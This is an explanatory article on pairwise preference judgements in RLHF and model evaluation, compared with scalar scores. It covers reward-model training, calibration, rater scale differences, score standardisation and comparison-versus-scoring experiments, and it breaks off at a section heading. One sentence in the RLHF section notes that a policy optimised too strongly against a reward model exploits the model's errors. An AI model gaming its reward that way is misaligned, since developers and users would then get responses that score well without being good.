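# Pairwise preference judgements in RLHF and model evaluation, and how they compare with scalar scores

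## Pairwise judgements and where they are used

A pairwise judgement is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Language model developers collect these judgements to train and evaluate their models, often instead of numerical scores. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A consists of three plain sentences about sunlight, air and scattered blue light. Response B covers the same ground but adds the term "Rayleigh scattering" and a formula with the fourth power of the wavelength. A reader choosing between them picks A because a child could follow it.

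If the same reader scores each response separately out of 10, she may give both a 7 because both are correct and well written, and the scores won't show which she prefers. Or she might give A a 7 and B a 6, while a stricter colleague gives A a 5 and B a 4. They agree that A is better, yet the colleague's score for A is lower than her score for B. The comparison avoids both problems, but it doesn't show whether either response is good, since A would still win if both were poor.

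In real data, annotators often prefer one of two responses that they scored equally. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then choose the better one and indicate by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). But roughly 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs. Other pairs had different scores but no overall preference, probably because annotators disagreed and their choices averaged out.

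A prompt is the text that a user sends to a large language model (LLM), and a response is the text that the model returns. A rater is anyone or anything that judges responses, such as a paid annotator, an ordinary user, or another LLM, which researchers then call an LLM judge. A scalar score is a number that a rater gives to one response on its own. Giving such scores is also called pointwise scoring.

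Comparisons can also be recorded as numbers, which makes them easy to confuse with ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered annotators six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and an extra option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They recorded each grade as an integer between −3 and 3. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such an integer looks like a rating, but the data have a different structure. The integer describes the gap between two responses, whereas a rating of 7 out of 10 describes one response. Lambert adds that developers usually train on comparisons and keep ratings, where they have them, as supplementary information.

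The method is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a scale for sensations, such as the perceived heaviness of objects, from judgements of two objects at a time. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model of paired comparisons that most reward models still use. Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). This brought the method into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

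### From judgements to a trained model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead has people judge examples and trains a network to predict their judgements. The process has four steps: sample responses, collect judgements, fit a reward model, and optimise the language model against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

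RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by training GPT-3 on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy picks its words at random according to those probabilities, so it can produce different responses to the same prompt, and developers can sample several.

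Raters then judge the samples. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and for each prompt they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two candidate responses at every turn, and picked the one to continue the conversation with. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

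In the third step the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and one response and outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, on the assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) that the chance of one response beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. RLHF still uses scalar scores because its last step needs one for each response, but the reward model learns to produce them from the raters' comparisons.

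That last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step and no further human labels. They also penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point, because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and optimising too strongly for its scores produces a policy that exploits its errors. Developers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

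Human judgement is the expensive part of the method, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) identifies it as the critical bottleneck. Developers therefore use language models for much of the rating. However, Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Wang and colleagues also used human annotators for their own HelpSteer3 dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, drawing on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

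RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly use the result of that check as the reward. Comparisons remain important where no such check exists, as with the pace or plot of a story. Some newer methods skip the reward model, but as Lambert explains, they train the policy directly on the same preference pairs.

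### Comparisons in evaluation

Outside training, developers use comparisons to check a reward model or LLM judge against human judgements, to choose the best of several responses, and to rank models.

Researchers usually check a reward model or judge by measuring pairwise agreement, the share of human-labelled pairs that the model ranks in the same order as people did. Random guessing would score 50%. *DualEval* (2026) reports this check for two reward models, using only pairs with a clear human winner. The researchers' own proprietary model predicted the winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. A public model did so in 70.8% and 57.3%. With so few coding pairs, 57.3% is barely distinguishable from chance.

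People disagree with each other about which response is better, so it would be odd to expect a reward model to agree with them 100% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their judgements predicted those contractors' preferences 72.4% of the time, and the preferences of contractors outside the training group 69.6% of the time. Agreement of about 70% therefore looks respectable. Researchers also check LLM judges against human preferences. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

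Best-of-n selection happens while a model is in use. The system samples several responses to one prompt, a judge or reward model picks one as the best, and the user sees only that one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge spots the best one, the user gets a response of quality 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is left to chance and the average quality is about 0.74. The outcome depends on how the judge ranks the responses to a prompt, whether or not its scores are accurate in absolute terms.

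Landesberg then tried this on 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 scoring four responses to each from 0 to 100. Choosing responses by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Part of the problem was the same as in the sky example. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, and when the responses were similar, it gave two thirds of the pairs the same score.

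To rank models, evaluators give two of them the same prompts and record which response a rater prefers for each prompt. The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also scored each response from 1 to 7. Chatbot Arena, a website introduced by Zheng and colleagues and now called Arena, collects pairwise judgements from the public. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. A statistical model can turn such votes into a single ranking of many models.

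### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for two largely unrelated properties. Scale calibration means that the same number stands for the same quality across raters, prompts and days. Probability calibration means that predictions come true at the stated rate. For example, if a judge gives one response a 70% chance of winning in each of many pairs, people should prefer that response in about 70% of them. Replacing scores with comparisons helps with scale calibration but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

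Formally, let Y be 1 when people prefer the first response of a pair Z, and 0 otherwise, and let q(Z) be the judge's probability that they will. The condition, as given in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid q(Z)] = q(Z).$$

The average is over a particular population of pairs, so a judge that satisfies the condition on one population may fail it on another, for instance when the developers start choosing unusual pairs for labelling.

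Reward models produce probabilities of this kind, because the gap between two responses' scores implies how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 point implies a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers compared these implied rates with people's actual choices. The rates were very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied. Both kinds were trained on comparisons, so the data format cannot explain the difference.

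Landesberg used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to compare pairs of responses. When the prompt asked for the probability that A was better, the answers were off by 0.12 on average, and probabilities computed from the model's word-by-word likelihoods were off by 0.27. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), seven of eight judges had much smaller average errors, between 0.027 and 0.058, while the eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was right about 10 percentage points less often than predicted. The good calibration came from first using human votes to fit the conversion from judge scores to probabilities.

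The choice between scoring and comparing does matter when reviewers use the scale differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who each score one item between 0 and 1. One is lenient and never goes below 0.6, and the other is strict and never goes above 0.4, so the lenient reviewer's item gets the higher score whatever its merits. Subtracting a constant from the lenient reviewer's scores would fix that case, but the gap between reviewers can vary along the scale. One reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 may correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Wang and Shah therefore assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores, by some rule that nobody else knows. If one reviewer judges both items, that assumption is enough to tell which is better.

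## Why a comparison cancels differences in how raters use a scale

Wang and Shah write each rater's private scoring rule as a strictly increasing function $f_j$, so that rater $j$ gives a response of quality $u$ the score $f_j(u)$. When the same rater judges two responses with qualities $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$u_1 > u_2 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f_j(u_1) > f_j(u_2),$$

so her order is the true order for every possible $f_j$. If another rater $k$ scores the second response, either of $f_j(u_1)$ and $f_k(u_2)$ could be the larger number, whichever response is better.

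Raters' functions differ a good deal in practice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's 3.65. Some annotators gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and others up to 81%. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) found that raters who had all scored the same translations from 0 to 100 used the scale very differently, which differences in the material could not explain.

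Instructions don't eliminate differences in how raters use a scale. The NeurIPS machine learning conference asked its 2016 reviewers to give a 3 or better to the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave a 3 or better, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Training helps more, but differences remain. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked errors, and a fixed formula turned the errors into scores. Individual raters' averages still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English-German translations and up to 30% for Chinese-English ones.

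### What subtraction removes

A linear scale shows which differences drop out. Suppose that rater $j$'s score for response $i$ to prompt $p$ is

$$s_{ij} = b_j + a_j u_i + c_p + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $b_j$ is the rater's shift, which is large for a lenient rater. The stretch $a_j$, a positive number, is how many points she puts between two responses that differ by one unit of quality. The prompt effect $c_p$ raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt, for example because raters mark every answer to a hard question down. The last term is random noise. Subtracting one rater's scores for two responses to the same prompt gives

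$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = a_j(u_1 - u_2) + (\varepsilon_{1j} - \varepsilon_{2j}).$$

The shift and the prompt effect are gone. The stretch is still there, although it can't reverse the order by itself. The noise can. If each noise term is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the rater orders the pair correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_j\,|u_1-u_2|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

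where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rater who squeezes her scores into a narrow band, but whose random errors are as large in points as everyone else's, will therefore misorder more pairs. The formula treats a comparison as two scores and a subtraction. People may not compare that way: Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue from their experiments that people don't score two items first when they choose between them, so the noise in a direct choice may be of a different size.

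Differences in how much raters stretch the scale matter again when raters report how much better one response is. For the same gap in quality, one rater may write "slightly better" and another "much better". Graded preferences such as those in HelpSteer3 therefore bring back part of the scale problem, though it doesn't affect which response a rater prefers.

Suppose two responses have quality 7 and 8, and that for a response of quality $u$, a lenient rater reports $0.5u + 5$ and a harsh rater reports $u - 2$.

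| Rater | First response (quality 7) | Second response (quality 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, $0.5u + 5$ | 8.5 | 9 |
| Harsh, $u - 2$ | 5 | 6 |

If the lenient rater scores the first response and the harsh rater scores the second, the worse response scores higher, 8.5 to 6. If they swap, the better response scores higher, 9 to 5, but the gap is 4 points when the true gap is 1. Either rater would rank the two responses correctly if they judged both.

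Differences in how raters use a scale cancel when the same person judges both responses to a prompt, even if she scores them separately. The lenient rater, for example, gives the two responses 8.5 and 9, which puts them in the right order. A pairwise question always has one rater judge both responses, but a scoring project has to be set up that way.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to have one rater judge every system's output for a document, even when raters make no pairwise judgements. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems, with three translators covering each document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a second study reproduced every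 significant difference found in the first. In English-German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled that rate compared with assigning translations without restriction. An intermediate design, which gave each rater the same number of translations from every system but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. The formula predicts this if the rater's shift cancels and the document's effect doesn't. The measure only shows whether repeated studies agree, so a consistently wrong ranking would also score well.

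### When the conditions fail

The cancellation requires one rater, one prompt, an increasing scale, and a criterion of quality that the raters share with whoever uses their judgements. The two-rater example shows what happens when different people score the two responses. A single rater can cause the same problem because, as Shah and colleagues note, raters' biases may change over time. If she grows stricter during the week and scores one response on Monday and the other on Friday, she is in effect two raters. In a pairwise judgement, she sees both responses in one sitting.

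If the responses answer different prompts, $c_p$ does not cancel, and a good answer to a hard question may score below a mediocre answer to an easy one. A comparison within one prompt, however, gives no information about $c_p$. Shah and colleagues point out that comparisons determine the qualities of items only up to a common shift. When a reward model is trained on comparisons within prompts, the data therefore leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

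A rater with only ten whole numbers to choose from will also give the same number to many responses she could tell apart, as the reader in the sky example did with her two 7s. Forcing her to choose between the responses removes these ties. Allowing ties makes the results depend on a private scale again, since each rater has her own idea of how close two responses must be to count as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators judged 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. After the researchers excluded one outlier, 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.68. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of pairs that each annotator called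 a tie ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

A difference in criteria is more serious, because a comparison preserves it completely. Suppose that a rater likes long answers, so that what she perceives is $u_i + \lambda_j \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the length of the response and $\lambda_j$ the strength of her taste. Her comparison then depends on

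$$(u_1 - u_2) + \lambda_j(\ell_1 - \ell_2).$$

If a rater credits half a unit of quality for every 100 words, she will prefer, by half a unit, a response of quality 7 to a response of quality 8 that is 300 words shorter. Hiring more raters won't help if most of them share this preference for length. It isn't always clear that the preference is a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of evaluating legal work, points out that good legal answers deal with edge cases and details, which may take more words. A fixed penalty for length could therefore remove credit for real quality along with the bias.

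Correcting for how each rater uses the scale can't resolve such differences. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that adjusting for strict and lenient individuals at conferences doesn't align research areas that apply different standards. Two reviewers from different areas may use the scale in the same way and still rank two papers in opposite orders.

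Comparisons don't eliminate careless errors either. Knowles and Lo note that a rater giving scores may be in a hurry, misread something, attend to a different aspect of quality each time, or nudge a sensitive slider with the mouse. Choosing between two responses removes the slider, but raters can still hurry or misread. Shah and colleagues gave online workers comparison tasks with known answers. Error rates ranged from 6% for judging which circle filled more of its box to 40% for judging which paragraph had more spelling mistakes. Unlike a shared preference for longer responses, independent errors tend to average out over many raters.

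What a rater has just read can also change her judgement. Knowles and Lo used quality-control items in which the same translated sentence appeared twice, once with its normal neighbours and once in a copy of the translation where other sentences had been deliberately damaged. Raters tended to score the sentence slightly lower in the damaged copy. An influence that lowers the scores of both responses in a pair equally acts like a shift and cancels. It doesn't cancel if it affects only one response, as can happen when two chatbots are compared and each answers after its own earlier turns.

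The opponent is also a kind of context. A mediocre answer rightly beats a terrible one and loses to an excellent one, so its tally of wins depends on which opponents it met. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes this problem at WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems. Raters there used to rank five translations of a sentence at a time. In 2011 the organisers noticed that frequent comparison with the human translation could hurt a system's results, while a poor competitor could help them.

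### Agreement measures that ignore the scale

The same algebra explains why people often use pairwise agreement to check automatic judges. Suppose a person scores four responses to one prompt as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three automatic judges score the same responses.

| Judge's scores | Mean absolute error | Pearson correlation | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 100% |
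| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 100% |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 83% |

The judge in the top row applies the lenient rater's rule, $0.5u + 5$. Its scores are far from the person's, so the mean error is large. Its Pearson correlation is still 1.00, because Pearson correlation subtracts each set's mean and divides by its spread, which removes the effect of a shift or a stretch. This doesn't remove the effect of a bend in the scale, so the judge that jumps from 3 to 10 has a lower correlation even though it never puts a pair in the wrong order. Pairwise agreement uses only the sign of each difference between scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change it.

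The judge in the bottom row has the smallest mean error but is the only one that misorders a pair. When picking the best of several responses, the ordering error is the one that matters. But the top judge has perfect agreement even though it gives a response worth 1 a score of 5.5. Using its scores to withhold responses below a 5 would let everything through.

Pairwise agreement is unaffected even when a judge's scale changes from prompt to prompt, provided that both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Such changes do affect a Pearson correlation computed over the pooled responses to all prompts.

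### Is the ranking the only usable part of the scores?

Miscalibrated scores can contain useful information beyond their ranking, even though any $f_j$ can change the numbers but not their order. Wang and Shah prove this using a case in which the rankings contain no information at all. They describe the opposite view as a common belief, and quote a 2011 paper that calls a bare 7 out of 10 "potentially useless". Many researchers have recommended discarding the numbers and keeping only the order.

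Two reviewers each score one of two items, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so neither can rank them. A decision-maker who can use only rankings therefore has to guess, and will pick the better item 50% of the time. Wang and Shah ask whether a decision-maker who sees the two scores can do better, however strange the reviewers' scales are. They assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the items' qualities and both scales after learning the decision-maker's rule.

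No deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same scores and assignment of reviewers, can guarantee picking the better item more than 50% of the time. The obvious rule is to pick the item with the higher score. The adversary can defeat it by choosing qualities between 0 and 1, letting one reviewer report the quality exactly, and making the other add 1. The generous reviewer's item always wins, and because items are assigned at random, the rule is right half the time. Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scoring item for some pair of unequal scores. The adversary can then give both reviewers the same scale, on which better items score higher, and set it so that the two items receive exactly those scores. The rule then picks the worse item under at least one of the two assignments, so it is wrong at least half the time.

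Wang and Shah's solution is to make the decision partly random. Let $d$ be the gap between the two scores. Their rule picks the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(d)}{2},$$

where $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as $w(d) = d/(1+d)$. With that choice, a tiny gap leads to something close to a coin toss, while a huge one nearly always favours the higher score.

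To see why this beats guessing, suppose that item 1 is the better one, and take its score minus the other item's score under each of the two possible assignments:

$$D = f_1(u_1) - f_2(u_2), \qquad D' = f_2(u_1) - f_1(u_2).$$

Adding them and regrouping by reviewer gives

$$D + D' = [f_1(u_1) - f_1(u_2)] + [f_2(u_1) - f_2(u_2)] > 0.$$

Both brackets are positive because each reviewer's scale is increasing. So $D$ and $D'$ can't both be negative, and if one of them is, the other is positive and larger in size. This means that when the wrong item scores higher, the gap is smaller than the right item's lead would have been if the coin had landed the other way. A rule that gives more weight to larger gaps therefore picks the right item more often than the wrong one.

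The lenient and harsh raters from the earlier example fit this pattern. When the lenient rater scores the worse response, it gets 8.5 and the better one gets 6, a misleading gap of 2.5 points. When the raters are swapped, the better response gets 9 and the worse one gets 5, a gap of 4 points in the correct direction. With $w(d) = d/(1+d)$, the rule picks the higher-scored response 86% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. It therefore picks the better response 14% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, or 52% averaged over the two assignments.

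An advantage of two percentage points is a weak reason to abandon comparisons. The advantage was also small in Wang and Shah's own simulation. With one honest reviewer and one who adds 1, their best version of the rule reduced errors by about 9% relative to guessing, so it was right 54 or 55 times in 100. When both reviewers were honest, the same version was right only about 62% of the time, whereas picking the higher score would have been right every time.

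Even with a large group of reviewers, half scoring one item and half scoring the other, the adversary can still hold the mean, the median and a count of wins to 50% accuracy, for example by giving one reviewer a bias so large that it decides the mean. Pairing the reviewers off, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote always does better than 50%. Wang and Shah extend the idea to full rankings, where each reviewer scores two items out of many. Their method starts from an order that agrees with every reviewer's ranking, then uses the scores to reconsider neighbouring items that could swap places without contradicting any reviewer's ranking. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this recovers the correct ranking more often than any method that uses the reviewers' rankings alone.

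So the belief is false, but in this model scores help only with pairs of responses that nobody has compared. Once a rater has judged both responses, her ranking settles which is better, and her scores add nothing. The proof for the two-item case still holds when random noise of the same kind affects every score, but Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* accepts their result but defends ranking because it takes less time. It estimates that a reviewer needs an hour to sort ten short summaries of papers and 15 minutes to score one, so the time needed to score each paper eight times would be enough to include each paper in twenty sorts.

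### Correcting the scores afterwards

An adversary is a pessimistic model of a rater. If raters differ in simpler ways, it should be possible to estimate each one's scale and undo it. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) describes earlier attempts that gave each reviewer a single additive bias, and others that allowed a full linear function. The most common correction in practice is per-rater standardisation. It replaces each score by its distance from the rater's own mean, measured in the rater's own standard deviations:

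$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\mathrm{sd}_j}.$$

If the scale is linear and there is no noise or prompt effect, standardising each rater's scores removes both $b_j$ and $a_j$, whereas subtraction leaves the stretch. If the lenient and the harsh rater each score both responses in the example, standardising turns both sets of scores into −1 and +1. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013) reported that standardising raised agreement between raters by up to 0.144 on the kappa scale, and WMT later based its official rankings on standardised scores. Standardising can also change which system ranks first. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), the Lan-Bridge system came first by raw scores but not by standardised scores.

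Standardisation doesn't remove the prompt effect. Raters in *ELQA* (2022) scored five candidate answers to each question. *ELQA* notes that standardisation ignores which answers belong to the same question, so it doesn't directly measure how a rater ranked those answers.

The larger difficulty is that a rater's mean depends on which translations she was given. If two raters scored different translations and one has a higher average, she may be more lenient, or her translations may have been better. Knowles shows that the scores alone can't tell us which. In her example, a score of 50 is standardised to 0 if the rater's four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, to 0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and to −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. One damaged sentence or one excellent human translation in the batch could cause that change, even if the raters were equally lenient. In Knowles's simulations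 with real WMT data, including an unusually good or bad system could change the ranking of the others. The problem was worse in some of the data, where the labels identified batches of work rather than people, so WMT standardised each batch as if a different person had scored it.

Small samples make the problem acute. Suppose that reviewers differ only in their shift, and that each gets $n$ papers at random. Subtracting a reviewer's mean removes her leniency, but it also removes the average quality of her $n$ papers, which varies by luck. A short calculation shows that the subtraction brings scores closer to true quality, as measured by correlation, only if

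$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{leniency}) > \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}{n-1}.$$

For a rater with 100 items, leniency needs to vary very little compared with item quality for the correction to help. For a reviewer with three papers, leniency must vary at least half as much as paper quality, and more if the scores are noisy. If each reviewer has only one paper, as in Wang and Shah's two-item case, the correction gives every paper a score of zero.

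Conference reviewers typically handle between one and six papers (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*). John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that his team had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful."

Standardising a reviewer's three scores can still help if reviewers differ enough. Ding and colleagues simulated 100 reviewers and 100 papers, with three papers per reviewer and three reviewers per paper. The reviewers varied widely in stretch as well as shift, and standardising their scores significantly reduced the errors in the final ranking. Using the reviewers' true shifts and stretches, which a real conference might estimate from earlier years, reduced the remaining errors several-fold. However, the simulated scales were perfectly linear, and real ones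 may not be.

In the translation study by Riley and colleagues, each rater scored many segments. Standardised scores gave the most stable rankings, but the gain depended on how the work was assigned. It was often modest when one rater scored all the systems' versions of a document and the work was evenly divided. It was much larger when translations were assigned to raters without restriction, and in English-Chinese, standardising could make up for that poor design entirely. This fits the linear model, in which having one rater judge everything from the same source already cancels most of what standardisation would correct.

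Having raters score some of the same items helps distinguish strict raters from those who were given worse items. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), evaluators working on different languages all scored the same 1,000 English translations against English reference texts. Because everyone judged the same material, a low average could only reflect the evaluators. The study corrected each language's scores by the difference between the consensus score on this common set and the average score from that language's evaluators. This adjusts for evaluators who score too high or too low overall, but not for those who use a wider or narrower range of the scale. It also assumes that people apply the same standard when they compare two English sentences as when they compare a translation with a foreign original. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption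 is open to objection.

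## Do people compare more reliably than they score?

When one rater scores both responses, her personal scale can't reverse their order. In that case, a direct comparison is only worth asking for if people make fewer mistakes when they choose between two responses than when they score each one separately.

Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 workers, whom they randomly assigned to score or compare. Both versions used the same questions. A worker who scored might estimate the distance in miles between San Francisco and Austin, while one who compared might say whether it was longer than the distance between Charlotte and Boston.

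To compare the formats, the researchers converted scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was larger, and they counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. Rating advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results had none, so for these two tasks "error" means how often workers contradicted each other.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
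|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

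These figures come from the final journal version by Shah et al. The 2014 version reported a much larger advantage for comparison on the city-distance task, where scoring had an error of 46% and took 305 seconds.

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but with only about 50 workers in each format, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. The clearest gains were in judging circles and piano notes. The format made little difference for taglines and search results, the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers. Workers choosing between taglines disagreed with each other 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

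Differences in leniency between workers can't explain the extra errors in scoring, because the researchers compared each worker's answers only with her other answers. If people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, scoring would do no worse than comparing, since anyone could subtract the written scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. Piano notes make this plausible. Most people can hear which of two notes is higher, but few know the frequency of either, so a worker asked to score them has to invent a number for each note and keep those numbers consistent.

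Comparing took 44% to 73% as long as scoring. But these times are for whole tasks, and the workers who compared saw the questions in pairs, so they may have had fewer answers to give.

### How much noise a comparison can afford

Even with fewer errors, comparisons aren't necessarily better than scores, because each one gives less information. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that a choice between two items provides at most one bit, while a score can take many values. They work out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for this.

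Suppose there are $d$ items and a budget of $n$ judgements, which the researcher spreads evenly. A score equals the item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the rater perceives the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, but reports only which item seems better. With scoring, each item receives $n/d$ scores, so the average squared error per item is

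$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For comparisons, the error of the best method in the worst case lies between two bounds:

$$b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

The factors $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on the noise and the range of possible qualities, but not on $d$ or $n$. Extra judgements therefore reduce the error at the same rate in both formats, and which format is better depends on the noise. Comparing is better if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is better if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

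With the constants in the 2014 version, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparing only when a score is at least nine times as noisy as a comparison, and for scoring only when a score has less than about a seventieth of a comparison's noise. Between these limits, it doesn't establish which method is better.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold. For many items of similar quality, comparing is more accurate per judgement when

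$$\sigma < \sqrt{4/\pi}\;\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c.$$

If people compared by scoring both items and subtracting, $\sigma$ would be $1.41\,\sigma_c$, and they would need about 57% more comparisons than scores for the same accuracy. Fewer errors in the table imply only that $\sigma$ is below $1.41\,\sigma_c$, so people can make fewer mistakes when comparing and still estimate quality less accurately than they would by scoring. When items differ greatly in quality, comparisons have predictable outcomes, so their noise must be even lower for comparing to give more accurate estimates than scoring.

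Whether people compare more reliably than they score may depend on the task. For three of their tasks, Shah et al. repeatedly sampled five workers who gave scores and five who made comparisons, then estimated the true values from each group's pooled answers. Scores gave slightly better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes, with a mean squared error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons did better for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330).

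Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For piano notes, tau was 0.513 with comparisons and 0.304 with scores. For city distances, it was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores. A tau of 0.085 means that the pooled scores misordered about 46% of pairs, yet oddly, individual workers misordered only 20% of the pairs checked. A few wild guesses could cause this by distorting an average of five scores. But the 2014 version reported identical pooled results with an individual error of 46%.

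### The same experts in both formats

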